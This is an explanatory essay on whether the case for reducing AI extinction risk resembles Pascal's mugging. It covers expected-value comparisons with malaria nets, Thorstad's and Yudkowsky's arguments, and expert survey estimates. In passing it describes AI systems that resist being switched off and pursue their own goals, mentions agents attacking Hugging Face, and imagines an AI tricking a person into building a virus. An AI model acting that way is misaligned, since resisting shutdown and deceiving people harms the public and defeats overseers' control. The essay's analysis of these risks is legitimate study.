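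AI fares better than biosecurity under the same treatment. When an effort lowers only this century's risk, by an amount f, Thorstad's model values it at f × v/r lives, where v is the number of people per century and r is the risk per century. Greaves and MacAskill's inputs put f at 10^-12 for each $100. With ten billion people a century and a 20% risk, the 100 lives in their restricted estimate fall to 0.05, which is two thousand times less but still double what malaria nets achieve. With a 1% risk, the result is one life per $100, or forty times what the nets achieve. One of the inputs is a guess that could easily be ten times too high, so the twofold advantage at 20% risk means little.

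People who want others to care about existential risk usually say that it is high. Thorstad argues that if risk is high and will stay high, saving humanity this century is worth less, because something else will probably destroy it later. An advocate who claims both high risk and astronomical stakes therefore has to believe that risk will soon fall by many orders of magnitude and stay low. Longtermists call this the time of perils hypothesis.

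Thorstad thinks there are reasons to doubt it. Yet his 20% column also rests on a doubtful assumption, since the estimates of 15% to 20% concern this century and nobody has shown that the year 5000 will be as dangerous. Some uncertainty either way seems right, and even a little of it favours the longtermist. If a person gives 1% credence to the hypothesis that risk soon drops to nearly nothing and the Earth later holds Bostrom's 10^16 lives, that alone contributes 10^14 expected lives and brings back the 100 lives per $100. Thorstad's correction therefore removes the astronomical stakes only for someone who is very confident that the danger will last. For everyone else, the argument comes to depend on a claim about the distant future that is hard to support with evidence.

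His other correction is to replace the number of people a planet could support, which Bostrom and others use, with the number demographers expect it to have. Women worldwide have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and a population shrinks when the average stays below two. Thorstad cites projections by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, which assume that the average settles at 1.66. In that case, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe happens. Thirty billion lives multiplied by Greaves and MacAskill's 10^-12 is 0.03 lives per $100, about the same as malaria nets.

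Fertility might recover. Groups with large families could come to dominate the population, but Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too. Technology has not reversed the trend so far either. Any projection over many centuries is uncertain, but Thorstad needs only the weaker claim that populations do not automatically grow to fill the available space.

Thorstad applies that claim to space too. In a model by Christian Tarsney, settlers spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending on human survival beats spending on global health as long as extinction risk stays below about 1.3% a century. If each colony instead takes a thousand years to become crowded enough to send out another, as Thorstad supposes, the risk has to stay below about 0.15% a century.

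None of this applies to digital minds, as Thorstad acknowledges. People could program digital populations to expand, and these might come much closer to their maximum size than human populations would. Most of the 10^52 consists of digital minds, so someone confident that they are possible and that their lives count can still hold that the stakes are very large. Perhaps that person should care more about the safety of digital populations than about ours, but Thorstad leaves readers to judge this conclusion.

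### Counting only people alive now

The case for reducing AI risk can also be made without counting future people. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of the institute Jacob Tsimerman founded for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety, although he is no expert and is unsure how worried to be. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

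The figure is 0.001 multiplied by a world population of a little over eight billion, so Gowers must mean a drop of 0.1 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%. If he meant a thousandth of a 10% risk, the answer would be about 800,000. Either way, the calculation doesn't count digital minds or depend on any view about the value of creating people. It uses the current population, which an advocate cannot inflate when somebody doubts the probability. A chance of one in a thousand is also 10^17 times larger than the one in Bostrom's calculation.

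This version can justify a lot of spending. Suppose each of those eight million people has thirty years left to live and governments will pay $30,000 to save a year of life, which is within the range many of them use. The reduction is then worth more than $7 trillion. Counting only its own 340 million residents, the United States would value it at about $300 billion. People don't have to be utilitarians or longtermists to accept this reasoning, which is similar to how a transport ministry decides whether to rebuild a junction.

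Gowers's claim is conditional, and he offers no evidence that an institute of mathematicians can shift the odds by that much. But a reduction much smaller than 0.1 points would be enough to justify the institute. If it spent $10 million, the same money could save 2,500 people through malaria nets, and the institute would match that by cutting extinction risk by about three in ten million.

The larger programmes fare worse against the best charities. A calculation in *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the break-even price at $234 billion for each percentage point of existential risk removed. Below that price, the spending saves present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's recommended charities. Greaves and MacAskill's inputs imply a price of about $1 trillion a point, which is too expensive, so AI reaches only 0.008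 in the last column of their table. But if the baseline risk is 1%, the bottom of the expert range they cite, the price falls to $100 billion and AI comes out ahead. The two causes break even at a baseline risk of roughly 0.3% to 0.4%. These prices assume that later billions achieve as much as the first, which is optimistic, and that the catastrophe kills everyone. Greaves and MacAskill also include futures in which an AI or a dictator rules permanently over a large population, where most of the loss falls on people not yet born.

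If we count only people alive today, whether reducing AI risk ranks above malaria nets depends on ordinary disagreements about risk and cost. A reader who puts the risk at 5% and thinks a billion dollars would remove 1% of it will rank AI well ahead. A reader who thinks the same money would achieve a hundredth as much will put the nets first. If the calculation includes 10^24 future lives, both readers would have to choose AI.

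The present-people version of the argument cannot put AI above every other cause as a matter of principle. It makes extinction only about 1% worse than Parfit's war that kills 99% of humanity, so preventing extinction gets no special status. A project with a 1% chance of averting a pandemic that would kill a billion people would save ten million lives in expectation, more than Gowers's mathematicians would.

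Astronomical stakes also don't guarantee that reducing AI risk should come first. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even under strong longtermism, the view that far-future effects matter most, many other efforts rival existential risk reduction in expected value. A book chapter by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden grants that most lives lie in the far future. According to the summary in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, the chapter then questions whether preventing extinction is unusual, because how many people will ever live also depends on changes in family size and on malaria nets, which save children who may have descendants.

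Counting only people now living does not save the argument Matthews heard at Google in 2015 either. If a $1,000 gift cuts the risk of extinction by 10^-17, it saves less than a ten-millionth of a life, while the same money spent on malaria nets saves a quarter of a life. To match the nets, the gift would have to cut the risk by about three in a hundred billion. At that rate, $1 billion would cut it by 0.003 percentage points, three times what Greaves and MacAskill assumed.

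## Does the AI argument have the structure of the mugger's demand?

The mugger in Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* names a bigger prize each time Pascal refuses. An advocate of AI risk reduction who counts only the eight billion people now alive cannot answer doubts this way, because the number of lives at stake is fixed. If a listener thinks the chance of helping is a thousand times smaller than the advocate says, the expected benefit falls a thousandfold.

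### Who sets the stakes

Counting future lives gives the advocate more room to raise the promised benefit, because Bostrom's estimates of how many there could be are 10^16, 10^32 and 10^52. Suppose a $1,000 gift cuts the risk of extinction by 10^-17, the figure Matthews used. On the lowest estimate, it saves a tenth of a life in expectation, which is less than the same money would save through malaria nets. If the donor declines for that reason, the advocate may reply that humans could settle other galaxies, which raises the expected benefit to 10^15 lives, or that computers could host minds, which raises it to 10^35. An advocate who brings in the higher figures only after a refusal is doing what the mugger does, answering a doubt about the gift's effect by raising the reward, even if every figure comes from a published paper.

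Unlike the mugger's offers, though, Bostrom's figures have an upper limit. They depend on how many stars humans could reach and how much computing a star could power, and anyone can check or dispute those inputs. Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Pascal's Muggle* that this difference matters a great deal. He had meant his puzzle to involve numbers that grow far faster than the descriptions needed to state them, and he now used a googolplex, which is 1 followed by a googol (10^100) zeros. If the mugger offered only a googol lives, a listener could reply that magic powers take more than 332 bits to specify. The prior probability of such powers would then be below 2^-332, or about 10^-100, so the offer would be worth less than one life in expectation. A reply of this kind doesn't work if the mugger offers a googolplex lives.

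The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, which limits the stakes, so Yudkowsky sees no comparable difficulty in calculations about humanity's real future. He thinks the number in Bostrom's dialogue is also too small to create the difficulty, since he would willingly put the probability that a random stranger has magic powers below 1 in 10^18. But an advocate who argues that known physics might be wrong, and that 10^1,000 lives might be possible, removes that limit and returns to the mugger's method.

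The two cases also differ in how the stakes relate to the probability. A liar can promise a large reward as easily as a small one, so a bigger promise from the mugger is a reason to trust him less. All doubts about his offer come down to whether he is telling the truth. The probability that engineers lose control of an AI this century, by contrast, has little to do with how many people would otherwise be alive in a million years. A listener who puts that probability at 5% can keep that estimate when someone brings up future generations, and can separately doubt how many people the future will hold.

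### What the asker wants

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky wondered whether he refused the stranger out of an instinct to resist arguments that "anyone could make". The stranger needs no knowledge to make his offer, and he keeps the five dollars whatever happens.

Bram Cohen, the creator of BitTorrent, suspects AI safety organisations of doing something similar to the mugger. In his version of the mugging, a man claims to be an alien whose ship has broken down, and promises that for $20 he will repair it, fly home and return with "$1 bazillion" worth of resources. Cohen imagines a planet whose people believe every such story, so that con artists end up with all its wealth and its economy collapses. He suggests that a wiser listener would ask for evidence, and explain that he would gladly help a real alien but worries about having nothing left for one if he pays an impostor first.

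Cohen then describes a series of bodies to which he gives the mocking name "The Pascal Institute for AI Safety". They make a show of working on safety without building any AI, he says, and "have accomplished diddly". He has no quarrel with safety work as such. He praises researchers who build AI systems with a strong focus on safety, and he expects the methods that deal with today's smaller problems to be the best way of handling larger ones. (He also thinks that stories in which AI brings utopia are just as plausible, which is a separate objection.)

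A reader objected that surveys put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, so the comparison with Pascal must be wrong. Cohen answered that his tiny number was a different one. He multiplied three factors in each case:

| Factor | The stranded alien | AI safety organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | Huge | Huge |
| Chance that the situation is real | Tiny (aliens are nearby) | "Small but not tiny" (AI causes a catastrophe) |
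| Chance that these people can deliver | Tiny | Tiny |

The reader conceded that hardly anyone thinks the organisations have a highly effective plan, and that MIRI has little hope of success even with $1 billion. But avoiding a catastrophe may not require a rescuer. People could coordinate to stop building more powerful AI, and the reader gave that plan a chance of at least 5%.

This reply is right that the two cases differ. Only the alien can fetch the treasure, so a listener who distrusts him has to give up on it. A person who distrusts one AI charity can give to another, write to a legislator, or support the researchers Cohen prefers. If every safety organisation turned out to be a fraud, AI systems would be just as dangerous. But the 5% is the reader's own guess at what a great many people might achieve by acting together, so it is no reason to give $20 to any particular organisation.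 Cohen's complaint is fair against a charity that cannot show results, though he names no organisation and examines nobody's work.

His planet example also illustrates the risk that donors who reward whoever describes the largest disaster will attract people who are good at describing disasters. Donors can avoid this by paying for results, or at least for a credible plan, as they would with any other charity.

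If the motives of people who warn about AI matter, so do the motives of people who raise money to build superintelligence. A fundraiser who asks the head of a large technology company for many billions of dollars, and promises him control of a superintelligence in return, resembles the mugger more closely in three respects than a person asking for caution does. He wants far more than five dollars, he decides how powerful the promised system will be, and he keeps the money if it is never built. If the warnings about AI are right, the investor also risks more than his money, because his investment helps to create the danger.

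The picture is partly unfair to investors, who have seen working products and can profit from systems that are far from godlike. An investor who thinks the project is fairly likely to succeed isn't betting on a tiny chance, and anyone who thinks the danger is fairly likely can make the same defence.

### The leverage penalty

A listener may trust the asker's motives and still not believe that one person could decide the fate of 10^52 others. The economist Robin Hanson turned this reaction into a rule, the leverage penalty, which lowers the prior probability of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people you could affect if it were true.

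Imagine a universe of 10^52 people in which a single person's choice decides what happens to everyone. Only one of them can hold that position, so before you know anything about yourself, the probability that you are the one is 10^-52. (Yudkowsky's version lets ten people share responsibility for an outcome and lets ten decisions settle each person's fate, which makes the limit 100 in 10^52.) Multiplying by the stakes gives:

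10^-52 × 10^52 = 1 expected life

If the mugger raises the number of lives to 10^60, the prior falls to 10^-60 and their product is still one, so he gains nothing by inflating his offer.

Saving one life for five dollars would still be more than 700 times as cost-effective as buying malaria nets. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the older penalty for complexity. If the story about magic powers takes even 20 bits to specify, its prior falls by a further factor of about a million. The stranger's offer is then worth about a millionth of a life, and five dollars would do far more good if spent on nets.

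In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle*, a listener who applies the leverage penalty turns down a mugger's offer to save a googolplex lives. He still refuses after the mugger tears open the sky and shows an image of himself at a keyboard, ready to press the button. The listener's prior was one in a googolplex, and overcoming it would take on the order of a googol (10^100) bits of evidence. A century of eyesight, at a megabit a second, supplies only about 3 × 10^15 bits. Whatever he saw, it would be more likely that his neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced the illusion.

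A few days later, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The listener works out that they would allow our descendants to create a googolplex people. Because people on Earth could prevent this by destroying themselves, the equations imply that we have power over a googolplex lives, so his rule requires him to reject them however well they fit. A rule is flawed if it makes a physicist ignore good data because of what the data imply about his own importance.

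The future at stake in arguments about AI is far too small to cause this problem. Yudkowsky considers a future of 10^80 centuries of life that depends on the roughly 10^11 humans who have ever lived. With his allowance for ten decisive occasions, the prior probability of being in that position is about 10^-68. Overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence, which he thinks we already have, because someone who looks around an ordinary room on Earth sees things that almost none of the universe's other inhabitants would ever see. The same calculation for one person with power over 10^52 lives gives about 173 bits.

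A person can accept the leverage penalty and still believe that people alive today have unusual influence over the future, because most of the improbability lies in being an early human. Yudkowsky supposes that 10,000 people in history make a major contribution to a project that saves the future. Narrowing 10^11 early humans to those 10,000 adds only about 23 bits of improbability. A critic who says that nobody could be that important would have to find it even harder to believe that he lives on Earth before anyone has settled the galaxy. Yudkowsky expects people in such a position to find plenty of ways to affect enormous numbers of lives with medium-sized probability, so they don't need to rely on tiny probabilities.

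He also warns against doubting selectively. A sceptic might accept a prior of one in a million without question, then explain away all the evidence against it because many people deceive themselves about their own importance. No evidence could persuade that sceptic, even though the prior is nowhere near as small as one in a googolplex.

The 226 bits distinguish people on Earth from the other inhabitants of an enormous future, but they are not evidence that the future will be enormous, because people whose species was about to die out would see the same things around them. Some philosophers even argue that our early place in history is evidence that the future will be short. The belief in a vast future has to rest on other grounds, including the assumption that humanity will become much safer, which Thorstad disputes. Even if the future will be vast, the 226 bits are not evidence that a particular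 gift would help to secure it. Yudkowsky himself thinks that applying the penalty to real charities is probably a bad idea.

We may also live in a simulation. If 10^20 simulated people have our experiences for every real person who does, our expected influence shrinks by the same factor. Expected influence over 10^52 lives would then fall to 10^32 lives, which is still astronomical.

Yudkowsky has doubts about the rule as well. Suppose the open sky counts as evidence of a billion to one in the mugger's favour. The listener raises his probability from one in N to a billion in N, multiplies by N lives, and hands over five dollars to save an expected billion people, while remaining sure that the man is lying. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious, and says that in real life he would conclude that his prior had been wrong. The rule also seems to impose no penalty on a bystander who has no decision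 to make, so the bystander could believe what the listener has to deny. Yudkowsky called the problem "wide-open". One attraction of the rule is that an advocate can strengthen the case only with better evidence, since a bigger future adds nothing.

### Balfour's pint of beer

The mugger's argument does not require magic. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* is set in a present-day pub, where a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a drink. This Pascal also maximises expected value, and he values every life equally, with no upper limit on the total.

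The stranger first hands Pascal excerpts from Bostrom and from the philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead. Pascal checks them online and accepts Bostrom's lowest estimate, 10^16 future lives. The stranger then says that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will kill everyone. Pascal gives this a probability of one in a billion. The stranger adds that the brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines and needs £2 to keep its electricity on. No other pub sells the beer. Pascal thinks that if the disease is real, there is a one in a million chance that the brewery story is true too.

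10^-9 × 10^-6 × 10^16 = 10 expected lives

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, which cuts the benefit to a tenth of a life. The stranger replies that a life lasts about 20,000 days and claims that the pint is still worth 200 of them (the correct figure is 2,000), and Pascal buys the drink.

Unlike Bostrom's Pascal, this Pascal already knows the size of the prize from sources he has checked when he names his odds, and the stranger never raises it. The mugging works with fixed stakes if they are large enough. To show how much the result depends on the stakes, the table keeps Pascal's odds at one in 10^15 and compares the pint with £2 spent on malaria nets.

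| What £2 buys | Expected lives | Expected days of life |
|---|---|---|
| Pint, no later extinction | 10 | 200,000 |
| Pint, 99% chance of later extinction | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| Malaria nets | about 0.0007 | about 14 |
| Pint, counting only people alive now | 0.000008 | 0.16 (four hours) |
| Pint, if extinction risk stays at 20% a century | 0.000004 | 0.08 (two hours) |

Pascal can therefore refuse if he counts only living people, or if he is confident, as in Thorstad's most pessimistic case, that the danger will stay high. But even a 1% chance that humanity survives for the full billion years gives the tenth of a life in the second row, which is enough to oblige him to accept again. He could instead lower his odds to one in 10^20, which reduces the value of the pint to two days of life, less than the nets provide. But Bostrom's paper also contains the figures of 10^32 and 10^52, which the stranger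 could use to offset the lower odds.

Some arguments for AI safety have the same flaw as the mugger's demand. The donors Karnofsky met and the people Matthews talked to at Google accepted whatever probability the listener chose and relied on the number of future lives to make up for it. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* describes this as reasoning in which "we can basically ignore the probability", and contrasts it with the precautions people routinely take against one-in-a-million risks. An advocate who argues this way has no reply to the stranger in the pub, who used the same sources and arithmetic.

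Greaves and MacAskill's estimate is harder to classify. A single $100 gift does more good than malaria nets only if future lives count, and the same is true of the pint. But ten million such gifts would fund a programme that they think would lower the risk by one in 100,000, whereas ten million pints would do no more than a single pint, since the electricity bill is £2. This difference is only as reliable as their guess about what the programme would achieve. Gowers's argument does not have the structure of the mugger's demand, because he counts only people alive now.

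Balfour then extends the problem beyond strangers who ask for things. As Pascal leaves, the stranger warns him that "the future of humanity itself" will mug him for the rest of his life. On the drive to one grocer, Pascal would pass an important diplomatic building and might crash into an envoy who is about to secure a peace treaty. Pascal answers that this grocer uses a calming blue for its branding and the other uses a fierce orange, so his custom might help the blue shop survive and one day soothe a politician who would otherwise have made a rash decision. The stranger is impressed, but replies that the two risks are unlikely to be exactly equal and that even the smallest difference decides where Pascal should shop. By this reasoning, Pascal has to choose every action this way, and might even have to commit murder.

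This part of the dialogue applies to anyone who holds that any reduction in the risk of extinction, however small, outweighs every ordinary good. Such a person may still rank AI research first, since a careful programme probably affects the risk more than their choice of grocer does, but they would have to choose their grocer by the same rule. Someone who thinks that governments should spend money to reduce a 5% risk of disaster has not accepted that rule, and neither has someone who buys fire insurance. The stranger suggests that Pascal could give up maximising expected value, but then says that he was joking.

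## Are estimates of AI catastrophe small enough to be Pascalian?

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger a one in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise. Most people who have publicly estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe put it between one in a hundred and one in two. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a prominent sceptic, at under 0.01%. Even that upper bound is a trillion times higher than Pascal's figure.

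A person can accept these estimates of the chance of catastrophe and still doubt that anyone could prevent it. The estimates are also only a rough guide to the risk without further action, because forecasters rarely say what they expect governments to do. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suspected that some optimists are counting on a ban or strict regulation. If so, those optimists would give a higher estimate of the risk without further action.

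### Surveys and forecasting panels

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest responses in December 2024 and released them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

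Survey respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was about 18%. The respondents answered more than a year and a half before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so their views may have changed again since.

The newest forecasts are from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the survey it ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, which would be at least 800 million deaths. Respondents gave estimates for two scenarios. In the slow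 one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

Most of the experts' medians were below the AI Impacts figure of 10%, and the highest, for rapid progress by 2100, equalled it. Extinction should be less likely than the catastrophe in the Institute's question, since killing everyone would normally involve killing 10% of people first. But AI Impacts also includes a future in which people survive and permanently lose control, which the Institute's question leaves out.

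Two other surveys cover different outcomes. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) consulted 272 experts in late 2025. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* lists what counted as a catastrophe in that survey, including losses as low as $100 billion. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises their replies.

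| When | Who answered | Outcome | Time span | Median or range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% | Portfolio |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts, assuming slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.08%, 1%, 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
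| May–June 2026 | AI experts, assuming rapid progress | The same | By 2030, 2050, 2100 | 1%, 5%, 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Late 2025 | 272 experts from 37 countries | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | By 2030 | Above 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk, out of 24 | IDM |
| November 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future | Before 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%; some declined to estimate | Omni |

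The MIT figures look alarming beside the others mainly because the threshold is so low that one very expensive cyberattack would meet it. IDM reports that an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament produced an estimate of about 3% for extinction from AI this century.

Superforecasters consider serious harm from AI likely. In the Institute's 2026 panel, their median probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%. The experts said 62% and the general public 35%.

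### Individuals, and the sceptics

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. In September 2026, he said of human extinction from AI, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compared this probability with the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs.

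Journalists have sometimes misreported Hubinger's time span. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but then restates the claim as extinction "by 2030". The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) uses "this decade". Both versions apply the same 10% to a period less than half as long, which makes it a much bolder prediction. Jacob Coxon, the colleague whose resignation prompted Hubinger's post, did refer to the end of the decade, which may explain the confusion.

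Other researchers' figures have their own conditions:

- Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, and calls that an absurdly high number. He said so in interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published, which SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes.
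- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%. A note in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that he gave no time span.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who said 70% without regulation or a joint slowdown, reportedly meant within three years.
- Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, said 20% in 2023, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has said 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes their wording. Bengio meant that AI "turns out catastrophic" and Amodei that something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization", and neither phrase has to mean extinction.

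*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates ranging from LeCun's "less than 0.01%" to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%. LeCun's figure is only an upper limit, so he might mean one in 20,000 or one in a trillion. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes LeCun's estimate as "effectively zero".

Many sceptics give no figure. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, objects that the predictions can't be proven false. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, disputes one scenario, in which AI wipes out humanity with an engineered virus. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares making such a virus to building with Lego without instructions, because one wrong temperature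 or one step out of order ruins it. He says that if this were easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

To find the beliefs behind these differences, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts on how far they agreed with various statements. Their answers formed two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool humans can control and switch off, and another that expected advanced systems to pursue their own goals and resist control. Asked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, industry professionals averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. But safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came from one fellowship in Cambridge.

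The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety. Some 63% of the sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that certain steps, such as avoiding being switched off, would be useful to AI systems with quite different goals. Field concludes that better explanations of such ideas should come first. He may be right, but people who find the danger implausible also have little reason to read about it, and his survey cannot show whether knowing little about AI safety causes the lack of worry or results from it.

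In his sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both, and these respondents seem to have thought the risks smaller than claimed but still worth researchers' attention.

### How far could the medians move?

A survey's median depends on the wording of the question. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who worked on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. One wording produced the 5% median. When 51% answered 10% or more, the median was at least 10%, so asking the same pool of researchers a different question was enough to double it.

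The rise in the median from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 is less dramatic than it looks, for a similar reason. People tend to answer in round numbers. Across the three wordings of the 2024 question, 51% of 1,489 people gave 10% or more. If around twenty of them had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The same researchers also gave inconsistent answers about dates. They estimated an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. The 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions is a good reason not to treat the 10% as precise.

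The choice of respondents can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending an event at Harvard. Before the event, they answered nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers in 2023. Their median answer fell in the 40–60% range, roughly ten times the researchers' median. People who go to such events are probably more worried than most. The organisers had also added a condition that AI development goes "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and asked more than two years later.

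The AI Impacts team thinks its survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less. A more common complaint is that worried people are more likely to reply. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, made this objection to the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15%, but credited the team with taking steps against the problem. The response rate for the newest survey was about 10%. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered criticisms of its method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and complained that misunderstandings had led people to underrate it.

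Hanania reports that a quarter of the respondents in 2024 gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 25% or more. In an extreme case, everyone in the upper half responded only because they were worried. If we discard their answers, the median of the remaining half is the lower quartile of the full sample, 1%. With a bias this severe, the true figure could be a tenth of the reported median.

Non-response bias could not easily bring the median estimate down to one in a million. More than half of everyone AI Impacts contacted would have to give estimates at least ten thousand times lower than the lower quartile of those who replied. Nobody can rule this out, because nine in ten never replied, but it would mean that respondents' views of the risk were very different from most of their colleagues' views.

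### Precautions against one-in-a-million risks

Greg Lewis, who works on reducing existential risk, argues that a probability must be far smaller than these estimates to count as Pascalian. People routinely take precautions against dangers that have about a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and nobody calls that a Pascal's mugging.

His main example is flying. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, so the chance of a failure on a typical trip is between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The chance that the failure causes a fatal crash is below one in a million. Airlines still use planes that can fly on one engine, and pilots still practise for an engine failure they will probably never see. Perhaps one building in a million collapses each year, and most people are glad that engineers inspect them anyway.

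One could object that airlines face the risk of a crash repeatedly, whereas humanity can go extinct only once. With millions of flights a year, a one-in-a-million danger per flight leads to crashes that an airline can count. But Lewis also gives the example of a planet-killing asteroid. He puts the chance of an impact at between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and most people think it sensible that astronomers look out for one.

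Ignoring small probabilities is a problem when the risk is repeated. Lewis estimates that crossing a road in Britain without looking carries about an eight in a million chance of serious injury. A person who ignored every risk below one in 100,000 would never look. The risk seems ignorable only if we consider each crossing separately, because crossing this way once a day for sixty years would carry a roughly one in six chance of serious injury.

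Lewis uses a probability of one in a million as a deliberately cautious threshold. He thinks one in ten billion could reasonably count as Pascalian and 1% definitely could not, but leaves the exact boundary open.

In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* (Thing of Things), Ozy Brennan reaches a similar conclusion as a doubtful outsider. For a magazine article, Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within ten years. They said 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Brennan does not believe these estimates, partly because people who find the arguments convincing go to work on the problem, while the unconvinced take other jobs. Someone surrounded by colleagues who say 99% may also come to think of 50% as moderate. Brennan adds that AI has done best at software, which its makers understand, and that the physical world may prove much harder.

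After all these discounts, Brennan's own guess is about 1%, roughly the proportion of people with red hair. People regularly plan around chances of that size. Brennan contrasts this with malaria vaccines, whose chance of killing everyone is truly Pascalian. Nobody writes worried articles about whether they will end humanity, and their developers would find the question absurd.

The table lists these estimates with other probabilities. The probabilities in the middle column are for different outcomes and time spans, so only their rough sizes are comparable.

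| Probability | AI catastrophe | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Irving | A coin toss |
| 1 in 10 | Median AI researcher; Hinton; Hubinger (slightly above) | The Jets reaching the playoffs |
| 1 in 100 | Brennan; lower quartile of AI researchers | Red hair |
| About 1 in 1,000 | Experts on AI killing over 10% of people by 2030, if progress is slow | |
| 1 in 10,000 | LeCun's upper limit | Engine failure on one flight, at the high end |
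| 1 in 1 million | | Lewis's cautious threshold; a planet-killing asteroid this century, at the high end |
| 1 in 10 billion | | "Reasonably Pascalian", for Lewis |
| 1 in 10^16 | | The promise in Bostrom's dialogue |
| 1 in 10^20 | | The stranger who offers to save 10^30 lives for five dollars |

### Where this reply runs out

These arguments don't answer someone who sincerely puts the risk below about one in a billion. Brennan accepts that people who try to reason about such small numbers mostly confuse themselves. At that probability, the benefit to people now alive is also trivial. A one-in-a-billion chance that all eight billion die amounts to eight expected deaths. If malaria nets save a life for $4,000, removing the risk entirely would be worth $32,000. It would be worth $32 million at one in a million, $3.2 billion at LeCun's upper limit, and $3.2 trillion at 10%. An advocate who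 wants a person at one in a billion to spend much more than $32,000 has to count the benefit to future generations, and the argument then does multiply a minute probability by enormous stakes.

Xing's objection suggests one way to arrive at such a low figure honestly. If nine separate things must all go right for an AI that is trying to kill everyone, and each has a one in ten chance, multiplying those chances gives one in a billion.

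The weak point is the assumption that the steps are independent. An AI able to design a deadly virus would probably also be good at getting around the other obstacles. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that he could easily imagine a smarter system tricking a person into building such a virus. There could also be routes to disaster that nobody has listed.

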